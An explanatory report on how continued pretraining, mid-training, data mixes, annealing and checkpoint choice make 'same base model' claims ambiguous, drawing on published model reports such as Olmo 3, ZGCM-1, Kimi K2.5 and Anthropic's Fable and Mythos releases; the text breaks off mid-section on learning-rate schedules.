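# What "same base model" claims leave out: continued pretraining, mid-training, annealing and checkpoint choice

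## Base models, training stages and what "same base" can mean

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text comes next. Developers build one in stages. The first and longest stage produces a base model, which can continue almost any text but does not behave as an assistant. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into the assistant that the public uses. Several assistants can start from one base model, and developers, journalists and researchers often describe two products as having "the same base".

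Two products said to have the "same base model" often differ in more than their post-training. Developers commonly train a base model further before post-training begins, on new data or on longer documents, and many publish little about it. If the products differ in manner or values, the cause may therefore be this earlier training, post-training or both. The difference can be attributed to post-training alone only if the two models were identical when post-training began.

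### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

Software first cuts text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. (In English a token averages about three quarters of a word.) Next-token training then runs through trillions of these. At each position the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the training program checks how much of that probability went to the token that really came next. The average penalty over a text of $T$ tokens is

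$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

where $x_t$ is the token at position $t$ and $p_\theta$ is the probability that the model gave it. If the model gave the right token a probability of one half, the penalty at that position is 0.69. If it gave the right token one chance in a hundred, the penalty is 4.6.

The symbol $\theta$ stands for the weights, the billions of numbers inside the model. Together with the architecture, meaning the fixed plan of calculations, they determine every probability the model assigns. Training changes the weights and leaves the plan alone. After each batch of text the program works out the gradient $g$, the direction in which the penalty rises fastest, and moves the weights a little way in the opposite direction:

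$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta\, g$$

The factor $\eta$ is the learning rate. Practical training software rescales $g$ before each step, but $\eta$ still controls how far the weights move, so the same text can change a model a lot or hardly at all, depending on $\eta$. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero late in training, in a phase they call annealing.

A checkpoint is a copy of a model's weights saved at one moment in training. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports on an openly documented model with 65 billion weights, for which the developers saved 360 numbered checkpoints. They had uploaded only 120 of them, because each takes up more than 100 gigabytes (65 billion weights at two bytes each would take 130). In practice, "the base model" is whichever checkpoint the developer chose for post-training.

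*Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of published recipes, places a distinct stage, mid-training, between general pretraining and the training of the assistant. Developers use it to shift the data towards selected sources, lower the learning rate and train the model on longer inputs (long-context extension). Alibaba's Qwen3 models, for instance, were trained on 30 trillion tokens of general text, then 5 trillion tokens richer in science, code and reasoning, then some hundreds of billions of tokens for long inputs. All three stages were pretraining in the sense that the task was still to predict the next token. Continued pretraining is a broader term for any further next-token training of an existing base model, on any data.

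Post-training changes what training rewards. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers. In preference training, people or other models compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever led to high scores.

The resulting model has a character, meaning stable tendencies in values, manner, self-description and conduct, as far as tests can measure them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 shows one way to measure these tendencies. Anthropic wrote about 2,100 short instructions for test scenarios and had two AI investigators pursue each one with the model under test, for a total of roughly 4,100 investigations per model. The conversations were scored for traits such as warmth, condescension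 towards the user, being a "wet blanket" (too discouraging or moralizing) and character drift (the loss of good traits over very long interactions). Mythos 5.1 scored worse than its predecessor, Mythos 5, on warmth, humour and the wet-blanket measure.

### Why a shared base is attractive

Someone trying to find out where that loss of warmth came from could write the character of a finished model as $C = f(B, P)$, where $B$ is the base model and $P$ is the post-training. If two models have the same $B$, any difference in $C$ has to come from $P$, because nothing else in the formula varies. Comparing them is close to a controlled experiment, and it takes little extra work because the developer has already run it. It also suggests looking first at post-training. Anthropic describes post-training as the part of its process that aims to bring Claude's behaviour into line with the company's constitution,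 a document that sets out the values it wants the model to have.

The argument applies only if both models share the same $B$, and outsiders may know too little to tell whether they do. For example, Anthropic describes the training of Mythos 5.1 as "the pretraining process" followed by post-training, without dividing pretraining into steps. It also gives the model a knowledge cutoff of June 2026, the month it launched Mythos 5, so some of the newer model's training data must postdate the older model. Anthropic may have trained a new base, updated the old one, or added the recent data some other way. The drop in warmth could come from any of the steps that changed, and the family name "Mythos" does not indicate which steps those were.

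### Five relations that go by one name

People use "same base" for at least five relations between two models. From the strictest to the loosest:

1. Identical released weights.
2. Post-training from the same checkpoint.
3. Different checkpoints of one pretraining run.
4. The same run plus further training on one side.
5. The same architecture, size or product name, and nothing more.

If the two products use identical released weights, they run the same finished model, including its post-training. They can still behave differently because each operator may use a different system prompt (standing instructions placed before each conversation), connect different tools, sample answers with more or less randomness, or put filters around the model. Users mostly cannot see these layers. When Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 in its own chat application, the safety instructions in the system prompt improved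 the handling of harmful requests without changing the weights.

The argument about character needs models that were post-trained from the same checkpoint. The unseen differences between them are then the post-training examples, the graders, the order of the steps and the randomness of the particular run, all of which the argument includes in $P$. But the boundary between mid-training and post-training is blurred. Mo and colleagues found that developers increasingly mix instructions and question-and-answer material into mid-training, so some of the work of making an assistant now happens before the stage called post-training. The term "base model" is also used loosely. *Making sense of OpenAI's models*, a 2025 attempt by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to reconstruct which OpenAI models descend from which, counts GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as base models, although it acknowledges in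 a footnote that both had already gone through some instruction tuning. Two reasoning models "from GPT-4o" might therefore start from the released assistant or from the raw text predictor it was built on, which is a different checkpoint and doesn't yet have an assistant's manner.

Different checkpoints of one pretraining run share their early training, but they may differ, without it being apparent, in the number of tokens they were trained on, the kind of text used later in training, and the learning rate when they were saved. These differences can be large. SmolLM2, a small open model in the survey by Mo and colleagues, trained on 6 trillion tokens of web text and code in its first stage, with code making up 10%. By the annealing stage, code had risen to 24% of the mix and mathematics, absent from the first stage, to 14%. The checkpoints at the end of these two stages come from the same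 run but are 5 trillion tokens apart.

Any later checkpoint is an earlier one plus further training, but in the next relation the further training lies outside the original plan, and often outside the original company. Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor, began as Kimi K2.5, a model by Moonshot AI. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers continued pretraining Kimi K2.5 on a large, mostly code-based data mix before they began reinforcement learning. Most of the computing in this stage used inputs of 32,000 tokens. A shorter phase extended the length to 256,000, and the stage ended with a brief round of supervised fine-tuning on coding tasks. Anyone who attributed every difference between Composer 2 and Moonshot's own assistant to post-training, because the two share a base, would overlook this stage. Cursor disclosed it, but when a developer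 doesn't disclose an extra stage, outsiders may not know to ask about its data mix, token count or learning rate.

In a similar case, DeepSeek built on its own base model. It post-trained V3.1 from a checkpoint it calls V3.1-Base, which it made by training "the original V3 base checkpoint" on 630 billion tokens with inputs of 32,000 tokens and then 209 billion with inputs of 128,000. V3 had gone through two such phases at a much smaller scale. DeepSeek doesn't make clear whether the new training began before or after those phases, so V3.1-Base could be either a continuation of the released V3 base or a sibling that branched off earlier.

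In the loosest sense of "same base", two models share only an architecture, a number of weights or a brand, and everything that training put into the weights may differ. Two models with the same architecture can start from different random numbers and train on different text. A shared product name guarantees even less. OpenAI announced a model named o3 in December 2024 and released a model named o3 in April 2025, with substantially different benchmark scores. OpenAI confirmed to ARC-AGI, the benchmark project that had tested the first model, that the released model was different. The AI Futures Project guessed that the December model was a post-trained GPT-4o and the April model a post-trained GPT-4.1. If so, OpenAI used one name for models with two different bases within five months. The group did not suspect deception, and thought OpenAI had given an available name to a cheaper model. It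 stressed that these were guesses, since OpenAI keeps secret which base each model was built on.

### Fable and Mythos: one model, two products

Anthropic's paired releases of 2026 are a good test of the scale because the company states how they are related. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (9 November 2026), Anthropic calls the two "the same underlying model". Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos is available to organizations that pass a verification programme. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the system card, says the only difference is that Mythos has more permissive safeguards.

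Anthropic's descriptions of earlier pairs show that it uses "same underlying model", which could be a loose phrase, to mean identical weights. Anthropic (2026) wrote in the June system card that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have "the same underlying model weights", and its September card for the 5.1 pair uses the phrase "identical model weights". Mowshowitz treats the 5.2 pair as continuing this arrangement. So Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 belong at the strict end, with identical released weights. Both products run the result of a single course of post-training, so neither post-training nor mid-training can explain any difference between them.

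There are still differences. The safeguards are mainly classifiers, separate AI systems that monitor the conversation for signs of misuse. At the June launch, Anthropic said that when a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5 about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or an apparent attempt to copy the model's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer instead. More than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, and Anthropic said that in those sessions Fable performed effectively the same as Mythos. In the apps, the switch to Opus was automatic and users were notified, whereas the programming interface blocked the request by default and returned a reason.

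Anyone who tests Fable as a product is therefore testing a mixture of models. At the June launch, Anthropic reasoned that Fable 5's alignment would be similar to that of Mythos 5 because they were the same underlying model. For the 5.1 pair, Anthropic checked how far this holds by running about 720 audit investigations per product with the safeguards switched on. Mythos 5.1 ran without the cybersecurity classifiers and was slightly more willing to help with forbidden hacking. Fable 5.1 ran with all classifiers and with fallback, and the fallback caused minor regressions on several measures because some answers came from a less aligned model. Shared weights did predict roughly similar behavior, and the remaining gap came from which model was answering.

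Ability scores show the same thing. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) pointed out that Anthropic's own results had a 5.1-point gap between Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on Terminal-Bench, which tests command-line work. Anthropic attributed the gap in a footnote to cybersecurity safeguards that interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking. paddo also recalls that when Fable 5 returned after a suspension in July, users were convinced it had become less capable. An outside benchmarking firm found that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was passing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. The users had noticed a real change in behaviour but wrongly attributed it to a change in the model.

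One detail from June complicates this division between weights and safeguards. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Fable 5 at first had a further safeguard against helping to build advanced AI. On such requests, Anthropic could limit the model's effectiveness without telling the user, by rewriting the prompt, by steering vectors or by parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A steering vector is a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity while it runs. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights and leaves the bulk unchanged. With either method, the model answering the request is not quite the one Mythos users get, even though the underlying weights are the same. Anthropic soon replaced this safeguard with an ordinary fallback to an Opus model and recorded the change in the card. Until then, models described as having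 the same weights and different safeguards could also have differed by a small amount of training.

### When does a base become a new base?

In the Fable and Mythos case, nobody trained the base further for only one of the two. When a developer does this, it is harder to say whether the two resulting assistants have the same base. Suppose a base model has completed 14.8 trillion tokens of general pretraining, the figure for DeepSeek-V3 in the survey by Mo and colleagues. Its developer turns one copy into assistant A, then trains a second copy on more tokens before turning it into assistant B.

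| Further tokens for B | Relative to the first 14.8 trillion | A real stage for comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.007% | a twentieth of the annealing phase of MiniCPM, a small open model (20 billion) |
| 100 billion | 0.7% | DeepSeek-V3's context extension (120 billion) |
| 5 trillion | 34% | Qwen3's second stage (5 trillion, after 30 trillion) |

Most people would probably say yes to the first row and hesitate at the last. But no single update separates an old model from a new one, since each moves the weights only slightly. The token count doesn't measure how far the weights have moved, because that also depends on the learning rate. If one update uses 4 million tokens, a billion tokens make 250 updates, and at ten times the learning rate they shift the weights roughly ten times as far. A hundred billion tokens at a very low rate might leave the model closer to where it started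 than a few billion at a high one.

Whether A and B have the same base depends on why you are asking. If the question is about descent, such as whose model this is, whose licence applies or where an inherited flaw might come from, then B has the same base as A in every row. Training on five trillion more tokens does not change which checkpoint the weights started from.

For tests of knowledge, whether A and B count as the same base depends on what the new text contains. A billion tokens is about 750 million words, or 7,500 books of 100,000 words each. If that text is last year's news, B may correctly answer questions about events missing from A's training data, so for a test of recent facts the two have different bases even in the first row, at a billion tokens. If the text is more web pages like those A was trained on, the difference may be too small to detect even at 100 billion.

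The *Composer 2 Technical Report* tested, on a small scale, how the amount of continued pretraining affects coding ability. It applied Composer 2's code-heavy continued pretraining to a smaller model, Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, at three compute levels spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale, then measured performance after reinforcement learning. The benefits of continued pretraining carried over to that later stage. For coding, then, the amount of continued pretraining has to count as part of the base, and crediting all of Composer 2's skill to reinforcement learning would overstate that stage's contribution.

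Character is the hard case because neither the amount nor the subject of the text shows in advance whether it will change. Even 0.7% of the training could matter, since post-training is also a small share and it turns a text predictor into an assistant. The AI Futures Project estimated that post-training probably takes less than 5% of all training computation for a model like GPT-4o. Developers do choose post-training data to change behaviour, however, and 100 billion tokens of computer code are less likely to do so than 7,500 books on how an AI should treat people. The code may well leave warmth and honesty unchanged, but someone has to test that before B can stand in for A. Until then, anyone who wants to attribute a difference in character to post-training should treat B's base as a new one from the first row on.

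For this comparison, it matters whether the extra training comes before or after A and B split from a shared checkpoint. If the developer had first trained the base on the 5 trillion further tokens and then made both A and B from the result, the two assistants would have the same base in the sense that the argument needs, however little that base resembled the earlier one. Training only one of them on a billion extra tokens after the split would weaken the inference more than those 5 trillion shared tokens. Similarly, the Qwen3 models went through three stages before post-training, but two assistants that both start from the last checkpoint make as clean a comparison as if there had been only one stage.

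The AI Futures Project states the strict view clearly in a footnote. If a company collects new internet text and pretrains an existing base on it, the resulting checkpoint "would effectively be a 'new' base model". The group was using knowledge cutoffs to sort OpenAI's products into families, and it doubted that post-training could move a cutoff. For that purpose, a refreshed base behaves like a new one. Extending the view to character is instead a matter of caution, because the refresh is a second possible cause of differences in character and nobody has ruled it out.

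There is also a fair case for the looser usage, since engineers need a word for a family of related models and "base" is the one they have. In the first two rows of the table, B shares its architecture and more than 99% of its pretraining with A, and very likely most of the same knowledge. Calling B a new base suggests that it was trained from scratch, and fails to credit whoever paid for training on the first 14.8 trillion tokens. The strict usage can also make the phrase almost useless, because a developer that updates its base before each release would never have two releases with the same base.

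Both uses of "same base" are valid, but confusion arises when a speaker means that two models share an ancestor and a listener infers that only post-training explains their differences. DeepSeek's description of V3.1 avoids this by giving the new base checkpoint its own name, V3.1-Base. DeepSeek trained V3.1-Base from the V3 base checkpoint on another 839 billion tokens, nearly 6% of the amount used in V3's general pretraining. V3 and V3.1 therefore have the same base in the sense of ancestry, but the extra training, as well as post-training, could explain why the two assistants behave differently.

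## Mid-training: the data mix changes before post-training

DeepSeek trained an existing base model on its 839 billion additional tokens. Many developers instead plan the extra training from the start, as a mid-training stage. In this stage, the model trains on a smaller, more selective collection of text, with a much higher share of mathematics, code and worked reasoning than ordinary web text. The collection often includes assistant-style conversations too.

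### How the stage works

Mid-training starts from a checkpoint that has been trained on trillions of tokens, mostly web text, and is improving less with each further trillion. *ZGCM-1* (2026) measured this slowdown in an open model with 7.4 billion parameters by testing 54 checkpoints from a pretraining run of 4.2 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, the model had made 92% of its total gain by about 2.5 trillion tokens. Code and harder mathematics were still improving, which is one reason developers give these subjects extra weight in mid-training.

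The developer then chooses a mix. Besides filtered web pages, mathematics and code, it usually includes question-and-answer text, instruction data (requests paired with good responses), reasoning traces (the step-by-step working a model writes before its answer) and agent transcripts (logs of a model using tools such as a search engine or a terminal to work on a task). Other AI models write much of this material.

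Developers choose the mid-training data mix largely by trial and error. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), the Allen Institute for AI's report on its open model family, describes a test called a microanneal that takes little compute. The team trains a checkpoint on 5 billion tokens from a candidate dataset mixed with 5 billion tokens of web text, then compares it with a checkpoint trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Datasets that improve the results go into a full-size trial mix of 100 billion tokens. The team ran five main rounds of these trials. They also briefly fine-tuned the resulting models on supervised data to see whether the gains carried over, so they chose the mix partly for how well the model would perform after post-training.

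These trials also show that an ingredient can improve one skill while weakening another. Quiz questions generated from Reddit threads raised a checkpoint's MMLU score from 55.6 to 58.8 but lowered its score on a mathematics test from 6.1 to 4.5. The effect was much bigger at full size, where the team tried two lopsided mixes of 100 billion tokens each. A mix heavy in mathematics, code and reasoning traces led to scores of 60.8 in mathematics and 35.6 in code, against 27.5 and 11.9 for a mix heavy in web text, questions and instructions. The first mix did worse on multiple-choice questions outside science, with 69.6 against 78.1. Although 100 billion tokens is under 2% of an Olmo 3 model's general pretraining, the choice of mix made these two bases easy to tell apart with a mathematics test.

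A model that trains only on new text tends to get worse at the old. The updates move the weights wherever the penalty on the new text falls, even if the penalty on web pages rises as a result. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and the standard remedy is replay, which means keeping some earlier data in the mix. If $\rho$ is the replayed share, training minimizes

$$L = \rho\, L_{\text{old}} + (1-\rho)\, L_{\text{new}}$$

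where $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the average penalties per token on old and new text. At $\rho = 0$ the old text drops out of the sum, and forgetting it costs the model nothing.

Developers keep very different shares of the original pretraining data in mid-training. OpenCoder, an open coding model in the survey by Mo and colleagues, drew 84% of its mid-training data from the original pretraining distribution. ZGCM-1 began at 13% and went down to 9%. The figures aren't strictly comparable, because "old data" may mean the same documents, the same proportions of sources or just the best part of them. In Olmo 3, 27.5% of the mix came from the first stage's web and PDF collections, but the web part came only from the top tenth by quality. This kind of replay protects the abilities that the chosen documents exercise better than it protects whatever else the model learned from the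 other nine tenths.

Mid-training resembles pretraining, usually with a falling learning rate. Even on the same text, it differs from supervised fine-tuning in which tokens count toward the loss. Supervised fine-tuning commonly counts only the assistant's words and treats the user's message as context. ZGCM-1's mid-training counted every token, including user requests and tool output, so the model learned to predict both sides of a conversation.

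Some teams run mid-training several times and average the weights. Ettinger and colleagues did this for the larger Olmo 3 model, which has 32 billion weights, using two runs that differed in their random seed. The average beat the two runs in mathematics by 2.9 and 1.6 points. According to the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026), Instella-MoE's developers made three versions of Olmo 3's published mix with slightly different science and reasoning data, trained one checkpoint on each, and averaged the three with equal weight. The resulting base model is therefore not a checkpoint from any single training run.

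### Where the surveys draw the line

Two surveys from October 2025 tried to define mid-training. Mo and colleagues define it by when it happens and what changes during it. Tu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training*, put more weight on purpose and method. They say mid-training keeps pretraining's next-token objective but uses a curated data mix to strengthen particular skills, while post-training introduces its own objectives and datasets.

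Tu and colleagues also separate mid-training from continued pretraining, a term they use more narrowly than this report does. They define continued pretraining as adding text from a specialized field without regard to the original data distribution or the state of the optimizer, which risks forgetting. Mid-training mixes in old data and continues from the earlier learning rate. This distinction is hard to apply to what companies now do. Lorica (2026), in *What I learned from companies training their own models*, describes firms that continue pretraining an open model on their own material, usually while keeping general data in the mix. Thomson Reuters, for instance, trained a Qwen model on a 200-billion-token mixture that included legal, regulatory and news text. If mixing in old data is the test, much of this work counts as mid-training, even though a different company does it long after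 the original developer has finished.

Tu and colleagues concede that developers use the term "mid-training" inconsistently. Microsoft's phi-3.5 team used it for a phase that added languages and long inputs, while the OLMo 2 team used it for a falling learning rate combined with a new data mix. Others don't use the term, or count the stage as part of pretraining, as the ZGCM-1 team does. A developer can therefore truthfully describe its process as pretraining followed by post-training even if it ran a large mid-training stage. Anthropic's two-part description of Mythos 5.1 is compatible with any amount of mid-training, including none.

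The border with post-training is more troublesome when comparing models' characters. Supervised fine-tuning also trains a model to predict the next token, so its objective differs from that of mid-training only in which tokens count toward the loss. Cursor included a short phase of supervised fine-tuning in what the *Composer 2 Technical Report* calls continued pretraining. Assistant-like text can also enter much earlier. The 12.5-trillion-token general pretraining corpus of *Motif 3* (2026) includes an NVIDIA dataset called Nemotron-Pretraining-SFT-v1, where SFT stands for supervised fine-tuning. Mo and colleagues list 10% instruction data in the first pretraining stage of IBM's Granite 3.0. Neither of these two models was a "pure" text predictor when its mid-training began.

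Researchers disagree about which training stage is best for instruction data. Tu and colleagues cite studies in which a small amount, around 1% of the training samples, reduced the instruction tuning needed later and made reinforcement learning more effective. Mo and colleagues call the question unresolved. The MiniCPM team found that such data helped more in mid-training than in fine-tuning, whereas DeepSeek found that adding 5 million instruction examples late in pretraining gave about the same gains as supervised fine-tuning. DeepSeek's result makes it harder to credit assistant behaviour to post-training. If the same examples work about equally well before or during post-training, a developer can choose the stage for convenience, and it may not be possible to tell from the finished model which one was chosen.

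### Olmo 3, with the whole mix in public

Olmo 3 is the best place to see how much assistant-like text a base model can contain, because the Allen Institute published all its data, code and checkpoints. Base training had three stages. The models trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in general pretraining, then 100 billion in mid-training, then 50 billion (for the model with 7 billion weights) or 100 billion (for the 32-billion one) to extend the length of input they could handle. For the larger model, general pretraining took about 44 days, while mid-training, including weight averaging and evaluations, took only a day and a half.

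Ettinger and colleagues list 24 datasets in the mid-training mix. Grouped by kind, they add up as follows.

| Kind of text | Share | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 27.5% | filtered general pages (22.5%) and a new crawl of mostly scientific and educational sites (5%) |
| Code | 20.0% | source files, and Python that a model rewrote for style and quality |
| Mathematics | 19.2% | synthetic problems, solutions and discussions |
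| Question and answer | 13.9% | quizzes from Reddit threads, reading comprehension from Wikipedia and the web |
| Reasoning traces | 8.3% | step-by-step working, mostly on mathematics and code |
| Instructions | 6.1% | examples from Tülu 3, a fine-tuning collection, and from Flan, an older set of tasks |
| Scientific PDFs | 5.0% | the better part of the first stage's papers |

Reasoning traces and instructions together make up 14.4% of the mix, or about 14 billion tokens. Including question-and-answer text raises the share to 28.3%, though a quiz question is less assistant-like than a request with a helpful reply. Some of the mathematics is also conversational, so any figure for assistant-like text is approximate.

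Olmo 3's mid-training mix has fourteen billion tokens of text in instruction or reasoning form, roughly nine times as much text as the whole post-training collection of its predecessor, OLMo 2 32B Instruct. *OLMoTrace* (2025), which describes a tool for finding the training documents behind a model's output, lists the older model's data as 4,575 billion tokens for pretraining, 34 billion from new sources for mid-training, and 1.6 billion for post-training. The comparison is rough because the two counts may use different tokenizers and post-training often goes over its examples several times. Dataset counts also leave out the new text that the model writes during reinforcement learning.

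Much of this material came from assistants that other companies had already post-trained, so Olmo 3 Base was trained to predict text from several such assistants before its own post-training began. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini wrote the traces in the new reasoning datasets, and further traces came from Alibaba's QwQ, Google's Gemini and NVIDIA's Llama Nemotron. The team's mid-training evaluations tested only ability, so they don't show whether the model picked up any of the assistants' manner.

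The team included the data to prepare the model for post-training and because it also improved the base model. In a comparison of mixes with and without reasoning traces and instructions, at the same total token count, the mix that included them did better on every group of base-model tests. In mathematics, it scored 48.7, compared with 43.1 for the mix without them. Even a developer who cares only about a base model's benchmark scores therefore has a reason to train it on assistant-like text.

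During mid-training, Olmo 3 Base read about a billion tokens of Tülu 3 fine-tuning examples, formatted as plain text with blank lines between messages. The team chose this format after testing whether to keep the special markers that show an assistant where each speaker's turn begins and ends. Models trained with the markers produced them during ordinary tests, and the score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 49.4 to 0, largely because the scoring program could no longer read the answers. When the same layout used ordinary words in place of the markers, the score was 46.0. Because the final format had no markers, anyone who looked for them in Olmo 3 Base's output would probably find no sign that it had trained on fine-tuning examples.

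### ZGCM-1: less replay, more agent data

ZGCM-1 shows what mid-training looked like by September 2026. Its mid-training stage used 600.51 billion tokens, about 14% of the 4.19 trillion used in general pretraining before it. Both the token count and the proportion are much larger than Olmo 3's. The team split the stage into three steps of 180, 240 and 180.51 billion tokens, with longer inputs at each step, and changed the data mix along the way.

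Mathematics and code each stayed near 20% of the mix. Replay of pretraining data fell from 13% (about 23 billion tokens) in the first step to 9% (about 16 billion) in the last. Over the same steps, agent data rose from 1.5% (2.7 billion tokens) to 3.3% (6 billion), and knowledge-heavy text rose from 10.5% to 14.2%. The last step contained more familiar material than the 9% suggests, because the team also kept training the model on shorter texts like those in the earlier steps. Around 71% of the last step's tokens came from texts of at most 16,000 tokens.

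Agent data deserves more attention than its share of the mix suggests, because it shows a model acting. The ZGCM-1 team kept complete transcripts and also cut general ones into single decisions. Each piece contains the task, the history so far and the latest feedback from the environment, and the model has to predict the next action. When the team could run the code in software tasks, it scored transcripts partly by the results. The team also took instruction data from Tülu and Flan, as the Allen Institute had done, turned it into running text, and rewrote some single exchanges as longer discussions. So by the end of mid-training, the "base" had been trained on many examples of an AI taking requests, choosing actions and responding to what happened.

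To check how this affected a later assistant, the team briefly fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the same supervised data. Between the end of general pretraining and the end of mid-training, scores rose from 29.6% to 72.6% on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions such as a word limit, and from 35.8% to 74.1% on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last checkpoint got three passes over the fine-tuning data and the others two, which may account for part of the rise. The team treats the curves as diagnostic evidence, not as a controlled experiment. Still, a 43-point rise in instruction following, a typical assistant skill, would be surprising if it came only from the extra pass.

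### Kimi K2 and K2.5: a second pretraining on a named base

Moonshot disclosed a far larger step. Its Kimi K2 model has 1.04 trillion weights and was pretrained on 15 trillion tokens of text. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report on the successor, reports that joint training on text and images "continues from a near-end Kimi K2 checkpoint" over an additional 15 trillion tokens. K2.5 therefore had about twice as much pretraining as K2 before post-training began. The term "mid-training" hardly fits a step this large, and Moonshot reserves it for a later stage that used higher-quality data and longer inputs.

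Other descriptions of K2.5 omit the words "near-end". Moonshot's announcement on the Kimi website describes K2.5 as building on Kimi K2 "with continued pretraining", and NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5*, a catalogue page, puts the training "atop Kimi-K2-Base". Taken literally, the NVIDIA page means that K2.5 was trained from the finished K2 base. According to Moonshot's report, the two models share nearly all of K2's pretraining, after which K2-Base got the last stretch of K2's run and K2.5 got 15 trillion different tokens. Moonshot doesn't specify how near the end the split was. The last stretch probably matters little next to 15 trillion tokens, but someone who wanted to repeat Moonshot's step could not start from K2-Base and be sure of having the same starting point.

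Moonshot says it extended K2's data distribution with new text, gave more weight to code, and capped how many times each source could appear, but it doesn't give the share of each kind of data. It describes the proportion of images only as "moderate". In its trials, a mix with 10% images from the start did better than mixes with 20% or 50% introduced later. If the final mix also had 10% images, the model was trained on another 13.5 trillion tokens of text.

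A difference in character between the K2 and K2.5 assistants could come from any of this, or from post-training. A similarity would also be hard to interpret, because Moonshot built the supervised fine-tuning data for K2.5 partly from answers written by K2 and K2 Thinking, a reasoning version of the same model. The similarity could come from the shared checkpoint or from training on those answers.

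### What developers publish

Most developers disclose about as much as Moonshot or less. Mo and colleagues could list only five models whose developers named their mid-training datasets (MiniCPM, Zamba-v1, MAP-Neo, OLMo 2 and SmolLM2), while their table of training stages covers at least seventeen. Almost a year later, the ZGCM-1 team still described the mid-training recipes, data filtering and agent transcripts of most competitive models as "proprietary black boxes".

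| Model | Amount | Mix | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | 100 billion tokens | every dataset with its share | from before and after mid-training |
| ZGCM-1 | 601 billion tokens in three steps | shares by kind of text, with data recipes | from before and after mid-training |
| Qwen3 32B | 5 trillion tokens | kinds of text, no shares | finished assistant only |
| Kimi K2.5 | about 15 trillion tokens | "increased weight" on code, no shares | finished assistant only |

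Developers most readily disclose the total number of mid-training tokens, often as a round number. That total is also the least useful detail for questions about a model's character, because 100 billion tokens could include 14 billion tokens of assistant-like text or none. The undisclosed share of each kind of data also matters for judging ability. Ettinger and colleagues found complete validation or test sets of common benchmarks in datasets that many developers use for mid-training, including Flan, and removed the matches from their own mix. When a developer doesn't publish its mix, outsiders can't tell how much of a benchmark gain comes from questions the model had already seen.

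The order of the data gets even less attention. A developer may report that instruction data made up 5% of a stage without saying whether it was spread evenly throughout or all came in the last few billion tokens. The timing could matter, because earlier research suggested that models memorize most strongly near the end of training. Ettinger and colleagues removed test questions mainly from the late stages for this reason.

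The label "base" can refer to a checkpoint from before or after mid-training. Olmo 3 Base is the model after all three stages, including mid-training. Another developer might release a checkpoint from the end of general pretraining as its "base", then run mid-training without disclosing it and build its assistant on the result. Researchers who compared that public base with the assistant would attribute mid-training's changes to post-training. If the public base comes from after mid-training, the comparison isolates post-training, but researchers may still underestimate how much the model has changed from a plain text predictor, because mid-training had already changed the base. Olmo 3's checkpoints allow both comparisons, but nobody outside Moonshot can make either one from the public release of Kimi K2.5.

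## Annealing and the choice of checkpoint

Developers usually lower the learning rate during mid-training, so the new data mix and the falling rate change the base at the same time. The falling rate affects the base even when the data stays the same. Annealing also gives developers more bases to choose from, because they can anneal a copy of a checkpoint while the original run continues at its old rate. An assistant may then start from the annealed copy, the checkpoint before annealing, an average of several copies, or an earlier point in the run.

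### Why the learning rate falls

A training run needs large steps early on to move the weights away from their random starting values. Later, the main obstacle is noise. Each update uses only one batch of text, often a few million tokens, so its direction depends partly on which text is in that batch. If the steps stay large, the weights keep jumping around a good setting without settling into it.

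Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Straight to Zero*, explain the trade-off with a standard result for plain gradient descent on a bowl-shaped loss. The expected gap between the current loss and the lowest possible one is at most

$$(1-\eta\mu)^t\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2+\eta\sigma^2$$

where $t$ is the number of steps, $\theta_0$ the starting weights, $\theta_*$ the best weights, $\mu$ the curvature of the bowl and $\sigma^2$ a bound on the noise. The first term is what remains of the random start. It shrinks with every step, and faster at a high rate. The second term doesn't shrink with time at all, and only a lower $\eta$ reduces it.

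Real language models don't have a bowl-shaped loss, so the formula is only a guide, but experiments on models of up to 1.7 billion weights agreed with it. The group trained a model with 610 million weights on 80 tokens per weight, with the learning rate falling in a straight line to zero. With 60% less computing, it reached a lower loss than the same model trained on 200 tokens per weight with the rate falling only to a tenth of its peak.

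Wen (2024), in *Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates*, conjectures that the loss landscape resembles a deep valley with a river at the bottom. At a high learning rate, the weights move along the valley but bounce between its sides, which keeps the loss high. When annealing lowers the rate, they sink towards the river and the loss falls sharply. If that is right, a checkpoint from before annealing scores worse on tests than its progress along the valley would suggest.

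### One run, several bases

Cosine decay was long the standard schedule. After a brief rise, called the warmup, the rate follows half a cosine wave down to its minimum:

$$\eta_t=\eta_{\min}+\tfrac12(\eta_{\max}-\eta_{\min})\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T}\right)$$

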